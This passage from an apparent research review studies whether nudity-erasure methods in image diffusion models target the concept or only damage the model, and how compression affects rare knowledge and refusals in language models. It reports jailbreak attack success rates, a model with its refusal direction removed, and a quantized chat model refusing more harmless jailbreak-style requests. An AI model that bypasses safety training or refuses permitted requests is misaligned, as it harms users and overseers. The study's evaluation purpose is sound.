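| Scissorhands | 100% | −63.2% | −95.3% | −80.6% |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −64.5% | −74.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | +0.7% | −64.5% |
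| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | not tested | −11.4% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | +1.4% | −14.7% |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | +0.3% | −1.8% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −3.0% | −36.6% |

EraseDiff and Scissorhands come close to the model that draws only black images. Scissorhands and SalUn kept producing the same backgrounds, such as brick walls, and EraseDiff tended to put a generic figure in the centre whatever the prompt asked for. A model in that state can't draw much of anything, including nudity. There is weak evidence that some targeting still occurred. EraseDiff drew about 6% as many single objects correctly as the original did, while none of its 200 I2P images counted as nude, which puts the true survival rate for nudity below roughly 1.5%. The evidence is weak because GenEval's everyday objects may be harder to break than nude figures.

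The results for ACE and UCE are much harder to explain with a purely general account. Under ACE, one of 200 nude images survived and mean composition did not change. Under UCE, 13 survived and mean composition rose slightly, probably by chance. With the rewritten prompts as the harmless comparison, the targeting factor t is about 0.006 for ACE and 0.07 for UCE, where 1 would mean no targeting.

Across methods, damage to composition also does not track nudity removal. The six versions that removed all the nudity lost from 2.8% to 83.7% of their composition score. MACE lost far more of its composition score than UCE but removed less nudity. If nudity disappeared because the model had become worse at drawing, the models that became worse at it should have removed more nudity.

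The original model gets the count right in only 28% of GenEval's counting images, and that figure rose slightly under both ACE and UCE. If nudity were lost because it is more delicate than anything in the benchmarks, so that even a light edit breaks it, other weak skills such as counting should have suffered too. Nude images may still have some special weakness, but complexity alone would not produce it.

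The rewritten prompts also reveal imprecise targeting. ResAlign-s, the more safety-focused setting of ResAlign, lost 5.7% of mean composition but 41.4% on the rewritten prompts. It seems to have removed much that is related to nudity, such as ordinary pictures of people, while mostly preserving unrelated subjects. ACE has a milder version of this problem. EraseDiff lost about as much on both kinds of prompt, which is consistent with uniform damage.

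### Spatial relations and pairs of objects

Averaged over the versions, the largest loss was 41.4%, in two-dimensional spatial relations, such as one object standing to the left of another. The losses were 29.4% for colour, 26.0% for texture, 22.9% for counting, 9.9% for shape and 6.6% for non-spatial relations, such as a person holding something. Averaging the 17 published rows gives slightly smaller losses, 37.7% for two-dimensional relations and 5.8% for non-spatial ones, but the order is the same.

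ACE's mean is unchanged because gains of 9.1% in texture and 5.8% in shape offset a 31.2% loss in two-dimensional relations. That loss is small in absolute terms, from 0.117 to 0.080, because the original model was already bad at this. The score on GenEval's position test fell by 15.4%, which is probably a difference of just two images. Every change in that column is a multiple of one thirteenth, so the original apparently placed objects correctly in 13 images and ACE in 11. ACE may well have harmed spatial composition, but the harm is tiny compared with its effect on nudity.

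UCE and AdvUnlearn damaged the model's ability to combine objects. Both drew single objects as well as the original did, but UCE lost 23.7% of its score for pairs and AdvUnlearn lost 43.2%. The product model can't explain these losses, because if each object succeeded independently, pairs should have survived as well as single objects.

A single exposed body part is enough to trigger a nudity detector, so damage that breaks pairs of objects but spares single ones should leave most nude figures intact. AdvUnlearn's complete removal of nudity therefore looks targeted rather than a result of fragility, even though the method also did a lot of harm elsewhere.

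### How the four main methods edit the model

UCE changes only the matrices that turn the encoded prompt into keys and values for attention. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, choose the new matrix W that minimises

Σ |Wc − v*|² over concepts to edit + Σ |Wc − W_old c|² over concepts to keep

Here c is the encoded text of a concept, W_old is the original matrix, and v* is the output that the concept should now produce. For nudity, v* is the output for an empty prompt, so the word "nudity" now has roughly the same effect as no text. The second sum penalises changes to any concept on the list to keep. Because the equation has an exact solution, the edit needs no training and takes under a minute.

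ACE works through guidance, the step that makes a diffusion model follow its prompt. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then combines them:

final = without + ω × (with − without)

At ω = 7.5, a common setting, the guided prediction equals 7.5 times the prediction with the prompt minus 6.5 times the prediction without it. *ACE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trains the prediction without the prompt to lean towards the unwanted concept, so subtracting it pushes every image away from that concept. This is meant to stop users from getting around erasure by editing an existing picture with a prompt that never names the concept. ACE also penalises changes to related concepts chosen by a language model. It pushes images away from nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it, which may be why it did more harm than UCE on the rewritten prompts.

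*Scissorhands* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) uses a much rougher method. It scores each weight by how strongly it affects the model's error on the unwanted images, resets the highest-scoring weights to random values, and then retrains the model to repair the damage. Wu and Harandi compare the reset to a targeted "lobotomy" and concede that keeping image quality high remains difficult.

EraseDiff trains the model to treat nudity prompts as if they asked for something else, such as "a photo of pokemon", while also training it to keep its other abilities. In the method's own paper, it was no more destructive than UCE, as its design would suggest. Other results conflict with this, and comparing them requires the standard measures of image quality.

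### What FID and CLIPScore miss

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception turns every image into a list of numbers. FID then compares the averages of those numbers (μ) and the way they vary together (Σ):

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. The formula doesn't include the prompt, so a model that drew a cat for every dog prompt and a dog for every cat prompt could have the same FID as one that drew the right animal every time.

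CLIPScore does use the prompt. CLIP turns the picture and the prompt each into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100. The score measures overall similarity and is poor at checking how many objects there are or which colour belongs to which object.

FID and CLIPScore can both look good even when composition is poor. In the April study, AdvUnlearn's FID was 18.48, close to the original model's 17.87, although it had lost over a third of its composition score. The small average loss in non-spatial relations is also suspect, because T2I-CompBench++ scores that category with CLIPScore. EraseDiff lost 97% of its colour score and its entire score for two-dimensional relations, but only 36% for non-spatial ones.

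FID does detect outright collapse, but reported scores for EraseDiff after nudity removal disagree. *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024) reported an FID of 17.01, while Komaei Koma and colleagues measured 73.11. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced AdvUnlearn, left EraseDiff and Scissorhands out of its nudity comparison because their FID exceeded 100. However, it reported a normal FID of 17.46 for EraseDiff after erasing the concept "church", so the collapse probably depends on the settings or the target.

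Even a method that does little damage when it removes one concept, such as UCE, can badly degrade images when it removes many. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 artists' styles at once, FID stayed at 15.09. With 500 artists it rose to 72.40, almost the same as EraseDiff's figure for nudity.

### DES and the TIFA test

DES retrains only the text encoder. It moves the encodings of unsafe prompts towards those of safe ones and makes the encoding of "nudity" resemble a neutral vector. It does little harm by the usual measures. Yousaf and colleagues found that FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23 and CLIPScore fell from 26.5 to 25.5.

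They then used TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with Question Answering), which turns each prompt into questions about the picture. For "three brown dogs", the questions might be whether there are dogs, how many there are, and what colour they are. A vision-language model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. The benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. DES scored 71.6 against 76.3 for the original model, a relative loss of 6.2%.

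This score is for individual questions, so the loss in whole images may be larger. If the questions were independent, the share of images with every answer right would fall by about a third, since there are 6.3 questions per image on average and (71.6/76.3)^6.3 is 0.67. That is an upper estimate, because questions about the same object overlap. The measured loss was larger on long prompts. On 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, DES lowered the score from 56.1 to 44.5, a loss of 21%. The benchmark and judge were different, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable, but AdvUnlearn and a method called STEREO also lost more than twice as much on the long prompts as on TIFA.

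Complexity does not explain which subjects lost the most accuracy. Under DES, accuracy on food questions fell by 13.0 percentage points, from 84.1 to 71.1, while accuracy on animal questions fell by only 4.3 from a similar 82.8, though a pizza is hardly more complex to draw than a horse. Food also had the largest drop under four of the other seven methods. Accuracy on spatial questions fell by only 1.2 points, but it had little room to fall because the original model got 52.9% of them right, which is close to guessing if most are yes/no questions. This result therefore doesn't contradict the large spatial losses in the April study.

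CLIPScore showed none of this. Its average for DES stayed near 0.30 in every category, food included.

### Crowded prompts and lost neighbours

Yousaf and colleagues traced the loss to the encoded prompts. The text encoder turns every prompt into a vector, with similar prompts close together. They measured how far a batch of B harmless prompts spreads out:

S = (1/B) Σ |z_i − z̄|²

Here z_i is the vector of prompt i, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average of all the vectors. Two vectors at right angles have a spread of 0.5. If safety training reduces the angle to 60 degrees, the spread drops to 0.25. The spread ratio is the spread after safety training divided by the spread before, which is 0.5 in this example.

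A second measure asks whether prompts keep the same neighbours:

J_i = (neighbours shared before and after) / (neighbours in either list)

This is the Jaccard similarity. If a prompt keeps four of its five nearest neighbours, the two lists share four prompts out of six distinct ones in total, so J is 4/6, or 0.67. If it keeps three, J is 3/7, or 0.43.

| Method | Spread ratio | Neighbour overlap | TIFA |
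|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0.71 | 0.50 | 63.1 |
| DES | 0.80 | 0.52 | 71.6 |
| SAGE | 0.96 | 0.63 | 75.4 |

Within DES, categories whose prompts had crowded together lost more on TIFA. The loss had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap. These correlations are strong, but they rest on 11 categories from a single method, and an extreme point like food, which had the lowest spread ratio (0.68), can make correlations look stronger.

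Also, crowding can only be a cause in methods that retrain the text encoder. UCE doesn't change the encoder, so its trouble with pairs of objects must have another cause.

### Repairing the damage without bringing back nudity

SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization), the method Yousaf and colleagues propose, adds two penalties to DES training. One applies whenever the spread falls below its original value. The other penalises changes to the original pattern of similarity between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. SAGE scored 75.4 on TIFA, against 76.3 for the unmodified model. Over five sets of unsafe prompts, most of them adversarial, its average attack success rate (the share of prompts that still produced nudity) was 1.2%, against 67.6% for the unmodified model.

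Because SAGE is so similar to DES, comparing them helps test whether DES suppressed nudity by damaging the model. If it had, repairing the damage should have brought nudity back. SAGE recovered 3.8 of the 4.7 TIFA points that DES had lost, but attack success rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. At most a small part of DES's safety gain can have come from the damage that SAGE repaired.

The separation isn't perfect, because some of the structure that supports harmless composition evidently supports nudity too. The final neighbour penalty shifts the encoded prompts towards "nudity" before comparing them, so that restoring the old neighbourhoods doesn't also restore unsafe associations. Without this shift, attack success on a smaller test rose from 1.1% to 4.3%, and to 14.0% on one set of adversarial prompts.

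SAGE also does some damage, losing 5.5% on the long prompts and 1.2% on TIFA. It did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where its TIFA score was 75.7, compared with 79.1 for the original model, and attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) instead leaves the U-Net untouched and changes only how the model uses the prompt. It reports fewer compositional side effects, with image quality broadly preserved.

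### A method whose effect could be general damage

The July results also give a rough estimate of t for each method. The table below shows each method's nudity rate on ordinary I2P prompts as a fraction of the unmodified model's 34.3%, and its average GenEval score as a fraction of the unmodified model's score. I2P is the fairest of the five unsafe sets for this purpose because the other four contain adversarial prompts whose odd wording might stop working after any change to the text encoder.

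| Method | Nude images surviving | Harmless score surviving | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 3% | 98% | 0.04 |
| DES | 3% | 93% | 0.04 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3% | 89% | 0.04 |
| MACE | 18% | 60% | 0.31 |
| SLD | 61% | 96% | 0.63 |
| SafeCLIP | 70% | 64% | 1.09 |

SafeCLIP retrains the text encoder to match unsafe prompts with safe counterparts. It reduced the nudity rate by 30%, but it also reduced the harmless score by 36%. Even if we compare nudity only with single objects, 78% of which survived, t is 0.9, so general damage could account for nearly all of SafeCLIP's effect on these prompts. SafeCLIP also damaged composition heavily without removing most of the nudity, which makes it less likely that the much lighter damage from DES explains its near-total removal of nudity.

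GenEval's short prompts differ from I2P's in length and rarity, so only the large differences in t are informative. The results also depend on which copy of the model is tested. MACE lost 15.9% of its GenEval score in the April study and 40.5% in the July one, even though the July average leaves out the position test, on which MACE did worst in April.

### No random change of equal size

Neither study compares erasure with a random weight change of the same size, or even with an ambiguous control like the random rotations tried in FLUX.1. Komaei Koma and colleagues compare erasure methods with one another and with the original model. Yousaf and colleagues do the same and also test their own method with parts removed.

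The closest thing to a random control is a test in *SalUn* (2023). SalUn normally retrains only the half of the weights that respond most strongly to the unwanted concept. The test applied the same retraining to randomly chosen weights in a small image model that was supposed to forget airplanes. Requests for airplanes then produced noise, and pictures of other things also got worse. Choosing the right weights therefore seems to limit side effects, but retraining almost any of the weights can destroy the target concept. However, only the location of the change was random, not its direction, because the retraining still used the airplane images. The evidence also consists of example pictures.

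A proper control would take little compute. For each erased model, researchers could measure how much the weights changed in each layer, then add random noise of the same size to that layer in a fresh copy of the original model. For UCE, they should add noise only to the key and value matrices. They would then count nude images on the 200 I2P prompts and score the images from the rewritten prompts, repeating the test with several random draws of noise.

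The result would matter most for EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn. Each would also need a control with enough random noise to reduce composition by as much as the method does, which is 83.7% for EraseDiff. If that noise also eliminated nudity, EraseDiff's 100% removal would be no evidence of targeting. For ACE and UCE, the control would test the remaining possibility that nude images are unusually easy to break. To support that possibility, the noise would have to remove over 90% of the nudity while barely affecting results on the rewritten prompts, and no result in either study suggests that it could.

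## Rare facts in pruned and quantized language models

The fragility explanation depends on rare abilities breaking before common ones when someone damages a trained model. Experiments on FLUX.1 gave little support for this, since random rotations removed far more pictures of Pikachu than of nudity. Compressed language models allow a cleaner test, because datasets of factual questions record how well known each subject is.

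### Early evidence from image classifiers

The idea gained support from research on image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several compression levels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the loss was uneven. On 5,136 of the 50,000 test images, the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. In a study, 85 participants judged that 59% of the affected images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and that 44% required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others.

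These images were already hard, since the unpruned networks got only about 40% of them right. Some of the changed answers were noise. Storing weights with 16 bits barely alters a network, yet it changed the most common answer on 2,019 images, while removing 30% of the weights changed it on 1,819.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) tested rarity more directly. Its networks had to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. After pruning 95% of the weights, the false positive rate rose by 50% for men and by 6% for women. A false positive for men is a man without blond hair whom the network labels blond. Men without blond hair are common in the data, so the rate at which the network misses blond men is a better test of rarity. The figures below are new calculations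 from the published error rates.

| Group | Recognised before | Recognised after | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost | Rise in misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 37.4% | 32.1% | 5.3 | 14% | 8% |
| Blond women | 80.9% | 73.2% | 7.7 | 10% | 40% |

Accuracy fell by more percentage points for blond women, the common group, but by a larger share of its starting value for blond men, the rare group. Someone could therefore use the experiment to argue that either group was affected more. The share of accuracy lost is the relevant measure for the fragility explanation, and it modestly supports the premise. However, the team pruned the networks during training, so the networks could adapt, unlike a model damaged after training.

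### Well-known facts lost a larger share

In August 2026, Wu, Semenova and colleagues ran a much larger test on finished language models in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. They applied 11 compression methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, three chat models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The mildest settings rounded weights to 4 bits or removed 5% of the layers, and the harshest rounded weights to 2 bits or removed 70% of them.

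The main test, PopQA, has about 14,000 factual questions and rates the popularity of each question's subject by its Wikipedia page views. Wu and colleagues divided the questions by popularity into equal thirds, called head (well known), middle and tail (rare). The other test, Head-to-Tail, has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general subjects. The models had to answer from memory.

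Two formulas describe the loss:

retention rate = accuracy after compression / accuracy before compression

relative retention shift = (group's retention rate − overall retention rate) × 100

A positive shift means a group kept more of its original accuracy than the dataset as a whole. The following invented scores resemble those of Llama, which answered 26% of PopQA questions correctly before compression and scored about 30 points higher on head questions than on the rest.

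| Group | Before | After | Points lost | Retention rate | Relative retention shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 16% | 12% | 4 | 75% | +21 |
| Middle | 16% | 8% | 8 | 50% | −4 |
| Head | 46% | 22% | 24 | 48% | −6 |
| All | 26% | 14% | 12 | 54% | 0 |

Compression removes more than half of the original accuracy on head questions and a quarter on tail questions, but head questions are still the easiest.

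On PopQA, Wu and colleagues found that the tail shift exceeded the head shift in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. On Head-to-Tail, it did so in 82 of the 105. These counts exclude one method that severely damaged two of the models at every setting.

The size of the effect varied widely. Three of the four 4-bit methods kept every PopQA shift within 5.3 points of zero. Removing half of the individual weights produced tail shifts of +16.5 to +28.4 and head shifts of −1.3 to −13.8. The gap between tail and head usually narrowed under the harshest settings, because the models could answer almost no questions.

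The 104 results come from three models, and many differ only in the strength of one method, so they are not independent. Some come from models with almost no accuracy left, where a few lucky answers can change the retention rate. Even so, results this consistent would be unlikely if rare facts generally failed first.

### How guessing can protect a low score

Low starting accuracy could produce much of this result. A model may guess which country an obscure village is in from the sound of its name alone. Wu and colleagues also counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere, which makes lucky matches more likely.

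Suppose a model gets 10% of the questions in every group right by guessing, and compression doesn't change that. Its 16% accuracy on tail questions then includes 6 points from knowledge, and its 46% on head questions includes 36. If compression destroys half the knowledge in both groups, accuracy falls to 13% on the tail and 28% on the head. The tail retains 81% of its original accuracy and the head only 61%, although the model forgot rare and well-known facts at the same rate. Even if the model forgot three quarters of the rare facts and half of the well-known ones, the tail's retention rate would be 72%, still higher than the head's.

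Answers that become correct by luck add to the problem. If compression turns 2% of wrong answers into right ones, the tail gains 1.7 points, about a tenth of its original accuracy, because it starts with so many wrong answers. The head gains 1.1 points, only about a fortieth of its original accuracy.

A second measure, the knowledge-loss rate, excludes these gains by counting only the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. The paper's formula divides by all questions in the group, but its reported rates reach 99.4% for a model that started at 26%, so they must be shares of the correct answers. On PopQA, Wu and colleagues found higher loss for head questions than for tail questions in 93 of the 105 combinations. On Head-to-Tail, they found this in only 48. The rate still counts a lucky guess as knowledge if the model makes the same guess before and after compression.

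The middle group helps test the guessing explanation. Llama started with similarly low accuracy on middle and tail questions, so a low starting score alone should have protected both groups. But when 5% of its layers were removed, Llama lost 19.1% of its correct tail answers and between 38% and 40% of its correct middle and head answers. Guessing could still explain this if tail questions are easier to guess than middle ones, which is possible because the two groups may contain different mixes of questions. Researchers could measure the guess rate by replacing the real subjects with invented names of the same kind and counting how often the model still gives the original answer.

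The evidence so far contradicts the claim that compression always destroys rare facts first, but it doesn't show that well-known facts are more fragile. If harmful knowledge is rare, its rarity alone is a poor reason to expect a small disturbance to remove it.

### Rare words that small models could no longer define

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, October 2026) gives the fragility explanation much better support. The researchers tested 27 compressed models of the kind people run on their own computers, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 429 rare English words and asked it to use each word in sentences and to define it. The lowest-precision files averaged about 2.6 bits per weight.

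When asked to use a given word in a sentence, Granite-4.0-H-1B, a model with a billion parameters, included the word 91% of the time before compression and 89% after. When asked to define words, it was correct 84% of the time before compression and 48% after. The original model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The compressed copy wrote that "dirge" was not an official English word, but still produced the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe." The sentence task is much easier, since the prompt supplies the word and a sentence counts even if it misuses the word.

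Two further comparisons address this difference in difficulty by using only the definition task. One added 100 common words. The other compared the rarest third with the least rare third of the rare words that a model had defined correctly before compression. The table lists six of the seven models below 2 billion parameters that had a copy at the lowest precision.

| Model | Change, common words | Change, rare words | Rarest third lost | Least rare third lost |
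|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-700M | +3.9% | −41.8% | 58% | 34% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | −12.0% | −43.6% | 57% | 37% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −7.6% | −49.0% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −29.6% | −61.1% | 73% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −36.7% | −66.6% | 80% | 53% |
| LFM2-1.2B | −13.4% | −29.8% | 51% | 21% |

In five of the seven models, rare words declined significantly more than common ones. In a sixth, LFM2-1.2B, both sets declined significantly, but the difference between them could be due to chance. In all six, among words the model already knew, rarer ones were more likely to be lost. In the seventh model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, losses did not depend on rarity.

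Singh and colleagues argue that their result doesn't conflict with the PopQA findings, because they measured word frequency instead of page views, and because models of 8 to 9 billion parameters were robust in their test too. The argument about size is incomplete, because Wu and colleagues used harsher compression and found heavy losses, with one 3-bit version of Llama losing 53% of its previously correct PopQA answers. A difference in starting accuracy may matter more. Singh and colleagues' uncompressed models defined 62% to 94% of the rare words correctly, so lucky guesses probably made up much less of their scores than of the PopQA tail scores.

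Even on PopQA, whether rare or popular facts suffer more depends on which part of the model is compressed. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) examines models that look up some information in a separate memory table. Reducing that table to one bit per value in a DeepSeek model lowered accuracy by 6.24 points on the rarest quarter of questions and 1.51 points on the most popular quarter. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) likewise reports that, among questions a Qwen model had answered correctly, new errors were more common for less popular subjects. These tables may hold much of what the models know about rare subjects, so damaging them is a less general disturbance than damaging the whole network.

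Quantization also differs from random noise. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compares real rounding errors in activations with random errors of the same size. When a few extreme values set the rounding scale, most other values round to zero, which removes part of the signal. Rotating the activations beforehand spreads out the extremes and makes the error behave much more like random noise. The paper describes the damage from quantization as lost knowledge of rare facts, but a safety researcher can't assume random noise of the same size would remove the same facts.

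Matching general damage is difficult too. Singh and colleagues found that compression raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by 47.6% in Granite-4.0-H-1B and 44.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. However, Granite lost 43.6% of its rare-word definitions, while Qwen lost only 3.6%. A control matched only on perplexity could therefore leave a twelvefold difference in the loss of rare knowledge.

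### Equal damage in small and large models

Larger models generally kept more rare-word definitions than smaller models at the same precision. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (November 2026) found the opposite effect of size in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, where they compared models with the same amount of internal damage instead of the same precision.

They studied a task in which a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads retrieve the missing name and raise its score relative to "John". The team switched off enough of these heads to directly remove 0.5 units of that advantage, then measured how much of the advantage the whole model lost.

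In Pythia-410M, the rest of the network made up for the entire loss and left the advantage about 0.05 units higher than before. In Pythia-12B, which has roughly 29 times as many parameters, 0.38 of the 0.5 units remained lost. Much of the difference comes from heads that normally suppress the retrieved name. They suppress it less when the retrieval signal weakens, which partly cancels the damage. The smaller model relied more heavily on these heads, so their reduced suppression offset more of the loss.

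The same kind of repair happens after quantization. When the team crudely rounded ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 units, but the final advantage fell by only 0.54.

Repeating a name from the prompt is a common and simple ability, but how well it survives depends strongly on the rest of the network. An ability's fragility therefore depends partly on the model. This also complicates Singh and colleagues' finding about model size, because quantizing to the same precision may damage a large model less. The large model could then keep more knowledge even if it repaired a smaller share of the damage.

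### Compression and multi-step reasoning

Arithmetic problems can separate complexity from rarity, because long problems may use the same familiar operations as short ones. In *The Quantization Trap*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped 1,319 school maths problems by the number of steps in the solution and compared Mistral-7B at 16 bits with a 4-bit copy.

On problems with one or two steps, the 4-bit copy lost 4.0 percentage points, or 6.9% of the original accuracy. With three or four steps, it lost 5.0 points, or 11.6%. If each step independently carried the same added risk of error, a 6.9% loss at an average of 1.5 steps would imply a loss of about 15% at 3.5 steps. The observed loss is somewhat smaller, which could be because the model sometimes recovers from an error.

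This evidence that errors build up over a chain of steps is much weaker than the direct proof Han and colleagues claim. The two groups contain about 1,080 problems in total, so a one-point difference between their accuracy losses could easily be chance. On problems with five or more steps, the original model got under 21% right, so its accuracy had little room to fall. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the 4-bit copies often did better than the originals.

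Other tests also mostly show that harder reasoning suffers more. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) found only marginal changes on the two easiest levels of a maths benchmark and much larger losses on the three hardest. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate curves for memorisation, application and reasoning, and found that reasoning was the most sensitive to precision.

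Pruning produced a larger gap in *UniComp* (2026), where one method left Llama-3.1-8B with 83.7% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 40.2% on reasoning tests. The knowledge tests were multiple choice, so correct guesses account for part of the retained score. If the original model had scored 65% on four-option questions, the pruned model would have kept about 73% of the margin above the 25% expected from guessing. That is still far more than 40%, so guessing probably explains only part of the difference.

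*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found instead that removing weights harmed memorised knowledge more than reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Long written reasoning may give these models more chances to correct a mistake, but the tests also differ in content and difficulty.

A complex answer can also fail because the model has lost just one of the facts it needs. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) tested models on questions that need two facts, such as finding the country where someone was born and then naming its capital. Quantization reduced success on the first fact by as much as 30.1%, but on the second by only 4.3% on average. A damaged model might therefore still produce dangerous instructions with ten easy steps, but fail to give a two-step answer that depends on one weakly learned fact.

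In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated Hooker and colleagues' approach on text classifiers and separated the complexity of a text from the rarity of its class. They pruned two older types of language model with eight methods, using four datasets and 30 training runs per setting. The texts whose labels changed were generally longer and contained more difficult words. In the two datasets where they compared class frequencies, the affected texts were spread across rare and common classes in roughly the same proportions as all the texts, except in the most frequent classes. This suggests that complexity matters even when the class is common, although a text in a common class can still be unusual.

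### Answers that were already close

Rarity and complexity may both matter because they make a model less certain. A language model scores every possible token before choosing one. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) links damage to the gap between the two highest scores, or margin. Suppose compression adds random error to the margin with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error would reverse a margin of 0.2 about 34% of the time, but a margin of 1.5 only about 0.1% of the time. Before compression, a model that always picks the highest-scoring token would make the same choice every time in both cases.

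This would explain why pruning changed predictions on images that were already hard to classify, and why small models forgot rarer words even among those they had defined correctly. It also allows for exceptions, because a rare fact with one distinctive answer could have a larger margin than a well-known fact with several plausible answers.

Matching harmful and harmless prompts by success rate would therefore be an incomplete control. The model might succeed on both sets every time before the intervention, but its harmful answers could have much smaller margins, especially where answering and refusing score about the same. For open models, researchers can read the scores directly and match the prompts on margins as well. For closed models, they can sample many answers to each prompt and look for harmless prompts whose answers vary as much as those to the harmful prompts.

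## Refusal in 4-bit chat models

When a chat model's scores for answering and refusing are close, a small change to its weights, such as rounding them to 4 bits, can turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal. In November 2026, Kaya compared three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, to their 4-bit copies. Unlike the image studies, this comparison included random weight changes of the same size as those from rounding.

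The main result is for Llama-3.2-3B, whose 4-bit copy complied 14.5 percentage points less often than the original on a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts. Kaya then registered a test with a predicted direction before running it on 400 new prompts. The dated plan is in a private repository, not a public registry. On the new prompts, the original complied 45.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 34.8%. An 8-bit copy complied 1.3 points less often than the original, a difference well within chance.

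Qwen3-4B's 4-bit copy complied 10.0 points more often on the first set of prompts, but the difference shrank to 3.8 points on the new set and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The remaining model, Qwen2.5-3B, became more likely to produce harmful content in a different test.

A language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. Kaya also labelled 800 replies from a different test by hand, without knowing which copy had written them. In that test, the judge missed many replies that Kaya considered harmful, so the size of Llama's fall is less certain than its direction. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, measured a fall of 7.2 points.

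### More refusals of harmless requests

To check whether a ten-point fall in compliance with jailbreaks was a safety gain, Kaya ran 210 harmless requests written in the same jailbreak style and 250 plain harmless requests that sound alarming. The last column below, calculated for this report, shows the change in odds, meaning the number of answers per refusal or other failure to answer.

| Prompts | Original answers | 4-bit copy answers | Change in odds |
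|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, jailbreak style | 45.0% | 34.8% | −35% |
| Harmless, jailbreak style | 90.5% | 84.8% | −41% |
| Harmless, plain | 82.8% | 83.2% | +3% |

The 4-bit copy also answered fewer harmless requests, but only when they were phrased like jailbreaks. The fraction of answers that survived was 77% for harmful prompts and 94% for harmless ones, giving a targeting factor t of 0.83, which suggests a little targeting. However, the original answered nearly all the harmless prompts and fewer than half of the harmful ones, so many more harmful prompts were probably close to the boundary between answering and refusing. The odds of answering, which allow for these different starting points, fell slightly more for the harmless prompts. A general push towards refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak would explain the declines for both kinds of prompt.

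The comparison on harmless prompts is weaker evidence than the main test. Kaya had not registered it, and only 22 labels changed, 17 towards refusal and 5 away from it. The scoring also differed, since a partial answer counted as compliance on harmful prompts but as refusal on harmless ones.

Harmful replies could also have become less common because 4-bit rounding damaged their content, as the fragility explanation predicts. A model that never refuses can be used to test this, because any drop in its harmful replies must come from their content. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) included a version of Qwen3-4B with the internal direction that produces refusals removed. They detected almost no refusals at any precision. On 313 forbidden requests, the model gave harmful answers 90.4% of the time at full precision and 87.5% at 4 bits, a difference small enough to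 be due to chance.

So about 97% of the harmful answers survived. The model and prompts differ from the Llama test. But if 4-bit rounding does little damage to harmful content when refusal doesn't interfere, such damage is unlikely to explain why Llama lost nearly a quarter of its compliant replies.

### Unstable labels

Most of the replies came from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so running the same weights twice gives identical text. Even 8-bit rounding changed most replies. On 562 harmful requests, only 35% of the 8-bit Llama's replies matched the original's word for word, and for the two Qwen models only 7% or 8% did. One different early token can change the rest of the reply, and a reply near the boundary between compliance and refusal can move from one to the other.

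This is why up to a tenth of the labels changed at 8 bits while the overall rate stayed the same. At 4 bits, about 18% changed for Llama and Qwen2.5-3B, which is close to how often two runs of the same model disagree when random sampling is on. With sampling on, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%.

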